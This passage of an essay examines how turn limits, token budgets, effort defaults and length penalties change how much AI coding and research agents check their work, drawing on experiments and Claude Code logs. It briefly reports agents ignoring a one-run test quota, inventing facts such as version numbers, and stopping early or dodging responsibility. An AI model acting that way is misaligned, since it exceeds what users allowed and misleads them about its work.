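| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |

The loosest limit cut costs by 24% to 68% and changed the solve rate by between −5 and +2 points. Each task was run once, so the changes in solve rate could easily be due to chance. The savings would probably be smaller in practice, because Gao and Peng turned caching off, which makes the late turns of a long run cost more than they usually do.

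At the tightest limit, most of the loss came from runs that submitted no fix. Claude submitted 84 fixes, and 60 (71%) were correct, compared with 75% without a limit, although the tasks it finished were presumably the easier ones. In this experiment, an agent that reached the limit got no credit for edits it had already made. A harness that submits the latest draft at the limit would lose less, but some of those drafts would be untested.

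The reminders seem to have mattered a great deal. Gao and Peng estimated the results without them by taking the unlimited runs and counting every solution that took too many turns as a failure. At the 25th percentile, Claude would then have solved 24% of the tasks instead of 60%. At the 75th percentile, the three models would have solved 63%, 54% and 54%. Agents that knew how many turns they had left mostly submitted something in time.

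Gao and Peng also tried a lower turn limit with a single extension for agents that ran out. Starting at the median and extending to the 75th percentile solved about as many tasks as a fixed limit at the 75th, and cost 12% to 24% less. They credit the savings to giving extra turns only to hard tasks. But agents can also finish easy tasks early under a fixed limit, so the lower number in the reminders probably made them work faster.

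On one Django bug, an agent with a fixed limit of 64 turns spent over 30 of them debugging a test script for 15 classes at once, and delivered nothing. Another agent finished its edits just as its 52 turns ran out, then used a 12-turn extension to run the tests and submit a correct fix. In repeated runs, agents succeeded four times out of ten with the extension and twice with the fixed limit, so this example is an illustration rather than strong evidence. It shows that either the work or the checks can use up the turns needed for the other.

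Harnesses can also use earlier runs to determine when to stop. With GPT-5-mini, the method in *EET* (2026) cut the cost of three coding agents by 19% to 55% without lowering any of their resolve rates.

### How test output fills the context window

Most tool results are short. The median in *TurnCost* was between 118 and 286 tokens, and large build logs were in the top 1%. But a few long logs can take up a lot of the context window. A 20,000-token test log fills 2% of a 1-million-token window, 10% of the 200,000-token window on some older models, and nearly a third of the 65,000-token window that the small Qwen model had in OpenCode. Caching makes the log cheaper to re-read but doesn't reduce the space it takes up.

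A long context also makes later checks less reliable. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, well before the window is full. A model reviewing its work at the end of a long run may therefore overlook a requirement given at the start.

The simplest remedy is to keep the output short. Pike (2026), in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, found that his company's agents were running unit tests with detailed output when all they needed was the word "success". But when a test fails, the agent needs to know what failed. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that a tool result that lacks necessary information can cause extra calls and slow the whole task.

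When the context window fills up, a harness can delete old tool results or replace part of the history with a summary (compaction). As NUI Lab's *Stop blowing your context window* explains, the model can no longer see any detail the summary leaves out. Those details may include information needed for checking, such as the exact error message, the edge cases the agent has already tried, or whether it ran the tests before or after its last edit. If the summary records only that all tests passed, the agent may skip a test run that a later change has made necessary.

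Compaction leaves an agent's files intact. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that an agent keep the status of each test in a structured file, save its work in version control, and run a basic test of the whole program before adding features in a new context window. Reading the files and rerunning the test uses tokens, but the agent doesn't have to rely on a summary of its earlier checks.

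### Models that wrap up early

A model may stop checking before it reaches any limit. Rajasekaran of Anthropic, whose game-building harness the previous section described, reports that some models begin to wrap up their work as they approach their own estimate of their context limit, which he calls "context anxiety". This tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction wasn't enough. The harness had to clear the context window and start a new agent with a written handover, which added tokens and delay to every run. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets.

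Sonnet 4.5 was one of the first Claude models to receive a running count of its remaining context. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the count was meant to help the model keep working to the end instead of guessing how much room it had. The current page lists many newer models that don't receive it, including Opus 5.5. A third-party copy of Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers not to show that model its remaining tokens or, if they have to, to tell it that it has plenty of context.

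Anthropic doesn't say that the count caused the model to wrap up early, and Rajasekaran's account contains no measurements. But if a low count does make a model wrap up early, the model will probably skip the last checks, because the draft already looks complete.

### Agents that can see their budget

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web research agents a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions with hard-to-find answers, an ordinary agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches and opened between one and two pages before it answered, so raising its limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed how many searches and page visits it made.

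The researchers then added a short note after every tool result, giving the number of calls used and remaining and some advice on how to use the rest. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent with the notes answered 12.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 10.3% for the agent without them. It used more of its budget, opening nearly twice as many pages instead of relying on search summaries, and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2.

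Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, BATS, in which a verification step compares each proposed answer with the clues in the question. If some clues remain unconfirmed, the system uses the remaining budget to decide whether to keep following the same lead or switch to another. Without the verification step, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 18.7% to 15.4%. On the other two benchmarks it fell by 1.4 and 1.0 points, but these drops may be due to chance because those benchmarks are much smaller. These versions stopped at the first answer that passed verification. When the system spent its remaining budget on new attempts instead, accuracy on BrowseComp rose to 24.6%, so the first verified answer was often wrong.

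### Asking an agent whether to continue

Showing coding agents their token use didn't noticeably change their spending or success rates in an experiment by Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 50,000 tokens and a live counter in its prompt. In over 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Telling the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens didn't help, and agents never used a tool for requesting more budget in over 5,000 turns.

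Ramp then forced the agent, when its tokens ran out, to call a tool that either extended the budget or ended the work. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally.

A high approval rate can be reasonable. If a correct fix is worth $50 and finishing costs another dollar, continuing makes sense even with a 10% chance of success, and the agent had no reason to value unspent tokens. The 18-point drop is more worrying because the wording of the question contains no information about the state of the work.

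Finally, Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, which received the task and a snapshot of the work but not the agent's opinion of it. This approver scored 1 point for approving a run that would succeed, 0 for approving one that would fail, and 0.5 for denying either. It should therefore approve whenever the chance of success is above one half. Ramp tested six models on 100 tasks, half of which would have succeeded.

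| What the approver saw | Correct decisions, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| The task and the state of the work | 49–67% |
| Also that about half of such runs succeed | 52–62% |
| Also the right recommendation from a "colleague" | 64–100% |
| Also the wrong recommendation | 6–52% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better when judging from the work alone. Ramp writes that the other four approved almost everything, but its figures imply that they approved 53% to 59% of runs. Ramp concludes that spending control belongs outside the agent. That is reasonable for enforcing a limit, but the experiment gives little reason to trust another model to decide when to extend one. Ramp also never compared the working agent's decisions with the approver's on the same tasks under the same scoring, so the results don't show that separating the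 two improved the decisions.

Yang and colleagues similarly asked a coding agent, at its first passing test, whether to submit. It answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the fix already passed the hidden tests. Using a fresh copy of the model as judge saved 14.0% of the cost, while the rule of stopping after two passes saved 20.8% on the same runs. Training the agent to imitate that rule worked better than asking it, saving 30% with an average loss of 1.2 points.

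Agents seem bad at rationing their own checks, at least without training. When the choice is theirs, they may stop a web search too early and keep going too long after a test passes. They seem to respond better to limits on turns and tool calls than to limits on tokens. One likely reason is that a model can plan around having ten actions left but is bad at predicting how many tokens those actions will use. The experiments also used different models and tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Agents don't always obey limits on actions either. Claude Code launched more than six test runs under a quota of one.

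### Keeping a reserve for final checks

Under a hard token cap, an agent can run its final checks only with the tokens left over from the work. An agent that can see its budget will have more left for these checks only if it plans ahead. A developer can instead reserve some tokens, which the harness releases for checks once the work is done or the rest of the budget has run out.

This example uses the prices and step sizes from the first example, with Opus 5.5 and caching. After 34 calls of work, 50 cents pays for a full test run, five calls to fix any failures, and a second test run. The table compares a single cap of $1.50 with a budget of $1.00 for work and 50 cents in reserve.

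| Calls the work needs | Cost of the work | Left for checks under the single cap | Left for checks with a reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $0.55 | $0.95 | At least $0.50 |
| 34 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 44 | $1.37 | $0.13 | $0.50, but the work stops after 34 calls |

In the last row, the single cap leaves too little for even one full test run. The reserve guarantees a test but stops the work ten calls early. The user then gets an unfinished fix, which may well be worse than a complete but untested one. A reserve therefore works best if the harness can pause and request more money. Here, another 37 cents would pay for the rest of the work and leave the reserve intact.

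The harness won't spend the whole reserve on most tasks. With a 30% chance of an error and the strong check from the decision rule, the tests flag about 22% of fixes, so the average cost is about 22 cents, compared with the check's value of up to $5.95.

The working agent also shouldn't be able to spend the reserve. Docker's software lets developers create separate named budgets for different agents, so an evaluator agent could have its own, as long as any cap on the whole run covers both. Shorter test logs also help. If the harness cuts each log to 1,500 tokens, the same two test runs and repair cost about 30 cents instead of 50, and the 20 cents saved pays for five more calls of work.

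## How response-time targets and default settings reduce checking

At 60 tokens a second, a model takes 50 seconds to write a 3,000-token review of its work, not counting the time to run any tests. Anyone waiting for the result has to wait that much longer, even if the agent has plenty of tokens left. Providers and developers therefore limit how much a model thinks and checks, often through default settings that many users never change.

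### What a delay costs

Sixty tokens a second is a realistic speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. At that speed, the same review would take 57 seconds, or 23 seconds in the model's fast mode, which is about 2.5 times as fast.

At the output price of Opus 5.5, the 3,000 tokens cost 6 cents. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, 50 seconds of waiting cost 83 cents, about fourteen times as much. The cost of a check in the decision rule then becomes

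*c* = *k* + *w* · *t*,

where *k* is the price of the tokens and machine time, *t* is the delay, and *w* is what each second of waiting costs the user. In the earlier example, four independent strong checks in a row were worth $5.95, $2.79, $1.02 and 17 cents. At 6 cents each, all four are worth running. At 89 cents each, the fourth isn't, and the third only just is.

If the developer has moved on to other work, *w* is close to zero, so a check that isn't worth running while somebody is watching can be worth running in an unattended agent.

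Running checks in parallel saves time but not money. Three reviewers working at once cost three times as much as one, but take only as long as the slowest. A repair, however, can't start until a review has found a problem, and the tests can't run again until the repair is done. A tight time limit therefore restricts repeated rounds of checking and repair the most.

### What fits into a conversation

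A voice assistant has very little time to check its answers. If it can pause for two seconds before speaking, a model running at 60 tokens a second can write 120 tokens, or about 90 words. That is enough to reconsider a fact or redo a small sum. A web search would add the time for the search itself and for another model call.

ChatGPT Voice can use a slower model for some questions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), it has been able since September 9 to hand searches and harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Users choose the model and its reasoning effort with the same controls as in text chat. The notes give no response-time target, so the two seconds above are only an illustration.

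This arrangement keeps most replies fast and reserves long pauses for questions that seem to need them. But it probably catches few wrong answers to questions that look easy, because nothing prompts the system to check them. In text chat, OpenAI leaves part of this decision to the user. People on the Free and Go plans can select "Think" on the web when they want ChatGPT to reason through a harder question.

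Anthropic's *Effort* recommends starting with medium or low effort for chat and other latency-sensitive work with Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the smaller Haiku 5.5, it recommends low effort for chat and short tool tasks, but warns that low effort in long agent prompts makes the model more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

### What the effort setting controls

The harness sends the effort level to the model with each request, and Anthropic has trained its models to respond to that level. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the level affects how certain the model needs to be before it considers a task done. At a higher level, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more of its work before returning to the user. At a lower level, it tends to ask for missing context instead of spending tokens to find it.

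Anthropic also suggests raising the effort setting if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and picking a more capable model if Claude had the relevant context, clearly tried and still failed. The first case corresponds to an agent that runs too few checks, and the second to one whose checks can't detect the error.

More effort can also make an answer worse. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* warns that a model may reach a correct answer, keep verifying it and then abandon it. In the decision rule, this is a false alarm followed by a harmful repair.

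### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, with high effort as the default. Some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. Over the next two months, Anthropic made three changes to cut delays or output, but later had to reverse or fix each one. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

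| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, more work within usage limits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn |
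| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final answers | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse than high effort, but it significantly shortened waits on most tasks and avoided the occasional very long ones. Anthropic made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog inside the program. After the first complaints, it added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users kept the medium default. Anthropic made high effort the default again after more customers said they would rather start high and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

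Most users stayed at medium, but that is weak evidence that it suited them. Some may never have considered the setting, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Long waits are also easier to notice than missing checks. A user sees at once that the program has frozen, but may discover a bug days later and have no reason to connect it with the effort level.

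A small loss in quality also matters more to some users than to others, so no single default suits everyone. Suppose medium effort saves two minutes and 20 cents in tokens per task but causes one more error per hundred tasks. For a developer who waits for each result and whose time is worth $60 an hour, medium effort saves $2.20 per task, so it is the better choice unless an error costs more than $220. A developer who runs agents unattended saves only the 20 cents, so high effort is better if an error costs more than $20.

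Nolan describes widespread speculation among users that Anthropic made the change because it was short of computing capacity, although a spokesperson said the company doesn't degrade its models to serve demand. Lower effort shortens waits and saves the provider computation on flat-rate subscriptions, so it's impossible to tell from the change alone which reason mattered more.

### Bugs and losses that tests missed

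The second change made it harder for the agent to check its work by removing its earlier reasoning. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, including its reasons for each edit. To save money, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once after an hour's break, when the cache had already expired. Instead, it deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and the constant changes to the prompt caused cache misses. Anthropic believes that these misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner, so the change probably made those sessions more expensive.

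The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later reran its automated review of the change with access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is only one retest of a known bug, but it fits OpenAI's finding that a code reviewer does better when it has access to more than the changed lines.

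The word limits also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the loss only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely because it appeared in both models. Anthropic doesn't explain the mechanism. The text between tool calls stays in the conversation, so the limit may have kept the model from writing notes it would have used later.

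Losses of this size are hard to detect. In the earlier experiment on restricting Claude Code's tests, reliably detecting a loss of 3 percentage points would have taken about 1,300 bugs. A provider can measure a shorter wait with far fewer tasks, so an ordinary internal evaluation of lower effort will tend to show the time saved more clearly than the loss.

### What one set of logs showed

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, tried to measure the decline using session logs. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed her analysis on Claude Code's public issue tracker on April 2. It covered 6,852 sessions with 234,760 tool calls.

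The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report posted by benvanik (2026). The logs cover four software projects and may come from one developer rather than a team, since benvanik describes the report as Claude's analysis of "my extensive data".

| Period (2026) | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
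| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Reading a file before changing it takes less compute than most checks an agent can make, but Claude skipped it for a third of its edits in the last period. The report describes new code inserted between a function and the comment that documents it, which Claude could have avoided by reading the file. Whole-file rewrites also rose from 4.9% of Claude's changes in the first period to 10.0% in the last.

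Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny. The report had blamed the decline partly on a setting that removed the model's thinking from the logs. Cherny explained that this setting only hides the thinking from the user and doesn't reduce it. He named two other changes that could have affected how much the model thought:

- With the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to *adaptive thinking* on February 9. The model now decided at each step how much to think, instead of working with a fixed budget.
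- In early March, the default effort fell to medium, which Cherny called a "sweet spot" between intelligence, latency and cost for most users.

He pointed out that users could raise the effort themselves, and said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers. In the discussion below his reply, one user wrote that he had learned of the new default only after output quality collapsed, and had lost perhaps a day fixing the results.

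### What the logs can't show

Most of the decline in reading came before the default changed on March 4. These are the weekly figures from benvanik:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
| --- | --- |
| January 26 | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |

The report's estimates of thinking length follow a similar pattern. The median fell from about 2,200 characters in the first period to 720 in late February and 560 in the first five days of March. It was about 600 from March 12, so it did not fall further after the switch to medium. The estimates are based on the size of a data field, which closely tracked the length of the thinking while the thinking was still visible.

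The new model and adaptive thinking fit this timing better than the effort default does. The default may not have applied to these sessions, since *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Laurenzo told Cherny her team had been using maximum effort for some time and that it hadn't helped.

The workload changed too. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in March, between five and more than ten across ten projects. An agent might read more when it starts on unfamiliar code and less when it makes many small corrections, and such effects can't be separated from a change in the model using the logs.

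The comparison period is also much smaller than the later ones. The 6.2% represents 72 edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two periods. Some of the counts also seem to conflict. The edit figures imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, but the report lists only about 1,500 model requests for all of February. That would be around ten tool calls per request, while the March figures imply fewer than two. At least one of the counts is probably missing some early logs.

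None of these figures measures whether the finished code was correct. User interruptions come closest, but a user who already distrusts the agent may stop it sooner. The report also relies on a script that blocked the agent when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but benvanik wrote it in response to such incidents, so the lack of earlier firings is weak evidence that the agent behaved better before then.

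The logs are still good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed in this developer's work, because the fall in reading was large and lasted for weeks. They can't show how much of the fall came from the lower default, or how common it was among other users.

In a later comment, Cherny described a more specific problem he found in five sessions from a user whose requests were all set to high effort. Claude was correct on the turns with deep reasoning, but adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning on the turns where Claude invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The sessions show that a high setting didn't guarantee any thinking on a particular step, but five sessions that a user sent in as failures can't show how often this happened.

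Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, adaptive thinking can't be switched off in any Opus model since 4.7, the Fable models, or the current Sonnet and Haiku.

### Saving extra effort for planning and verification

More effort can also backfire when the time limit is strict. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes tests at LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. The team ran its own coding agent with GPT-5.2-Codex on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, each of which has a time limit.

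| Reasoning effort | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "xhigh", the maximum, throughout | 53.9% |
| High throughout | 63.6% |
| "xhigh" for planning and verification, high for the work in between | 66.5% |

Trivedy attributes the low score at maximum effort to timeouts, since more reasoning can more than double the time and tokens a run takes. Suppose a task has a 20-minute limit, which allows 72,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second. At high effort, the agent writes 10,000 tokens to plan, 25,000 to build and 10,000 to verify, and finishes in 12.5 minutes. If maximum effort doubles all three, planning and building take 70,000 tokens and leave only 2,000 for verification. Using maximum effort only for planning and verification brings the total to 65,000 tokens, which take about 18 minutes.

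The advantage of the mixed setting is uncertain. Its 2.9-point lead over high effort is fewer than three of the 89 tasks, and Trivedy writes that trial runs with different splits didn't differ much. The gap between high and maximum effort is more convincing, because it is almost nine tasks and has a clear explanation. But that gap depends on the time limits, and Trivedy notes that real coding work usually has no strict time limits. Without them, maximum effort might have scored best.

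Effort was only one of several changes. The agent's most common failure had been to write a solution, reread its code, decide it looked fine and stop. The team added instructions to run tests and compare the results with the task, and a reminder that intercepted the agent before it finished and sent it back to verify. As time ran out, the harness also warned the agent to finish its work and start verifying. All the changes together raised the score from 52.8% to 66.5%.

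Trivedy doesn't report the effect of each change, so we don't know how much of the gain came from verification. The team also used failures on the benchmark to improve the harness and then measured the gain on the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. Trivedy expects stronger models to make many of these safeguards unnecessary.

### What the defaults are now

OpenAI lowered a default before Anthropic did. In September 2025, it let ChatGPT's paying users choose how long GPT-5 thinks. According to a copy of the release note at Devicebase (2025), the default became "Standard"; for Plus subscribers, it had been the longer "Extended". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* links the new controls to complaints that GPT-5 was sometimes too slow.

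After reversing its own cut on April 7, 2026, Anthropic set an even higher default for its next Opus model. Later that month, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* announced "xhigh" as the default for that model, one level above high. Its more recent models mostly start lower:

| Model | Default in Claude Code | Default through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | xhigh | high |
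| Opus 5 | high | high |
| Fable 5.1 | high | high |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | medium |
| Sonnet 5.5 | medium | high |
| Haiku 5.5 | medium | medium |

Opus 5.5 is the default model in Claude Code on all of Anthropic's plans, so most users who leave the settings alone are back at medium effort. But effort levels aren't comparable between models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or exceeded Opus 5 at high on coding and office work, and it tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Medium effort today may therefore involve more checking than high effort did in the spring.

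Even so, Anthropic recommends high effort when a task needs careful checking or will probably involve edge cases, and gives bug fixes in existing code as an example. Coding agents are very commonly used for this kind of work, which includes the leap-year fix. In tests on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Claude tested more edge cases and verified more of its work at higher effort levels. Users who chose high effort for earlier models may have to choose it again, because Opus 5.5 ignores the older form of that setting in their personal settings file.

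Raising the effort only for the final check has become cheaper. Changing the effort level for a whole request can invalidate the cache. In the 20-call task priced earlier, doing this before the last call could add up to 24 cents, more than the cost of a full test run. With Opus 5.5 and several other current models, a developer can instead change the effort for a single message and keep the cache. A harness can then run the task at medium effort and the review at high effort. The user waits longer but pays only for the extra thinking.

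## How training for shorter reasoning changes checking

Turn limits and effort settings change how much a finished model checks its work. Developers can also change this during training by penalizing the model for the tokens it uses.

### How a length penalty prices a check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. To discourage long reasoning, developers can subtract a penalty from the score:

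*R* = *correct* − λ · (*tokens used*),

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a check takes 500 tokens and raises accuracy by 1 percentage point. It adds 0.01 to the average reward and costs 500λ, so the reward favours dropping it once λ exceeds 0.00002 per token.

The penalty makes one correct answer worth 1/λ tokens. At λ = 0.00002 that is 50,000 tokens, which cost $1 at the output price of Opus 5.5, so the training favours the amount of checking that would be right if every error cost $1. An error cost the customer in the leap-year example $50, which would correspond to a penalty of 0.0000004. That customer would want the check, since it costs 1 cent and saves 50 cents on average.

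No single λ suits every use, because the reward counts all errors equally. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the mistake would spoil a throwaway script or a payroll run. A check that catches one error in a hundred runs looks wasteful in the other 99, even if that error would have been very serious.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common variant that penalises length only in correct answers, so the average penalty is smaller on hard problems. The reward is 1 − γ · (*tokens used*) for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the rest of the answer takes 5,000 tokens, keeping the 500-token check raises the expected reward as long as γ is below about 0.00002 when the model is right 80% of the time, or about 0.00006 when it is right 20% of the time. Even so, the paper reports that simply combining a length penalty with the reward for correctness often lowers performance.

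Part of the problem may be how the training compares attempts. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes a group of attempts at the same problem and measures how far each one's reward is from the group's average. In its standard form, it then divides by the spread of the rewards. If every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels λ, the weight on the length penalty. Even a tiny penalty then pushes towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one. With 16 attempts and a 1% chance in each of an error that the check would catch, 85% of groups contain no such error, so in those groups the check only adds length. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different algorithm because length penalties can make a model's behaviour collapse abruptly under GRPO.

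*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.0003, fifteen times the threshold in the example. But its penalty applies to the difference between the output's length and the length requested in the prompt, so a check that fits within the requested length incurs no penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to adjust its checking to the space available. Words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. The longer outputs also had eight times as much text, so they contained roughly sixteen times as many of these words.

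The model came within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics, but missed it by 20–40% on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy still rose with length on science questions and law-school admission tests, which the model wasn't trained on. The relationship was weaker on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### How often a recheck changes the answer

Whether a penalty removes anything valuable depends on what the rechecks achieve. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to competition mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models. They found where an answer first appeared in each solution and studied everything the model wrote after it.

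More than 90% of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. They made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% includes passages that confirmed a wrong answer, which count as missed errors under the decision rule. Most of the time, though, a good check should confirm a right answer.

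Kang and colleagues then stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer. This reduced token use from 15,125 to 10,601 per problem and accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the reasoning after the first answer had removed about a fifth of the errors. At the output price of Opus 5.5, the extra tokens would cost 9 cents per problem, or about $2.40 per additional correct answer. That is very cheap for most professional work, though expensive for a practice question. A second version allowed more rechecking on problems where a small classifier predicted it would help. It saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

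*Self-Verification Dilemma* counts rechecks separately from changes of strategy and finds that between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier step. To see what the rechecks contributed, the researchers used a classifier to detect sentences that begin a recheck, then inserted a sentence telling the model to move on. A selective version did this only when more than 80% of similar past rechecks had found nothing. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per problem on five mathematics benchmarks.

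| Model | Normal | All detected rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0%, 11,361 | 79.6%, 10,071 | 81.4%, 10,386 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7%, 8,386 | 64.2%, 7,467 | 65.8%, 7,736 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9%, 10,293 | 81.2%, 8,988 | 83.5%, 9,379 |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the loss is probably real. Dividing the lost accuracy by the saved tokens gives break-even penalties between 0.00001 and 0.00003 per token, close to the value in the invented example. Training with a λ above this range would favour dropping all of these rechecks, even though they would prevent one error for every $0.75 to $1.90 spent at Opus 5.5 prices.

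Selective suppression left accuracy about the same, which suggests that many rechecks are redundant. *DoubtLess* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method, in which a small model steers a larger one towards briefer wording as it reasons. The method cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning tokens by 31% on seven benchmarks without changing accuracy, apparently by removing redundant checks and keeping useful ones.

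In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) rewrote a model's earlier reasoning as compact notes before the model continued. Its later reasoning was usually shorter, and in a coding case study the model repeated its verification less after reaching a candidate solution.

### What happens to accuracy under a length penalty

Yu and colleagues penalised rechecking separately from length. They counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often introduce second thoughts, and lowered the scores of correct answers based on both the number of these words and the total length. The two penalties together could subtract at most 0.2, so a correct answer scored at least 0.8 and a wrong one scored 0. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including the easy GSM8K and the hard AIME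 2024.

| Method | Average tokens | Average accuracy | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 7,558 | 55.4% | 78.5% | 30.0% |
| Original model, reasoning skipped | 2,092 | 42.5% | 70.0% | 14.4% |
| Length penalty (TLMRE) | 3,019 | 56.8% | 84.3% | 25.8% |
| Adaptive length reward (LASER) | 4,365 | 59.4% | 82.3% | 28.8% |
| Penalties on second thoughts and length | 3,331 | 61.2% | 87.3% | 34.2% |

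The plain length penalty improved results on easy problems and worsened them on hard ones, although one benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. When Yu and colleagues penalised only second thoughts, accuracy rose by 5.6 points and length fell by 30%. Adding the length penalty shortened answers much further but raised accuracy by only another 0.2 points.

Shorter answers probably helped this model partly by letting it finish more problems. The researchers cut off every answer at about 16,000 tokens, and the original model averaged over 12,000 on AIME, so many of its attempts probably ran out of room. The comparison also lacks a model with the same extra mathematics training and no penalty. The gain therefore doesn't show that checking had been making the model less accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, 2.7 points, while writing 35% less text. It also did slightly better outside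 mathematics, scoring 64.1% on MMLU with 742 tokens per question, up from 63.4% with 1,257.

Counting words such as "wait" is also a crude way to measure checking, because a model can stop writing them and still redo a sum. In *ExpThink* (2026), the number of such words, including "but" and "however", fell by 78.8% while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. But the number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, so the words became only about 43% rarer per step.

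Other experiments found clearer losses. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by over 56% and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. Penalizing every step equally severely hurt performance on AIME. The paper's own method puts most of the penalty on steps that seem unimportant. It used an average of 3,486 tokens, compared with 4,676 when the penalty was spread evenly, and average accuracy was 53.4% in both cases.

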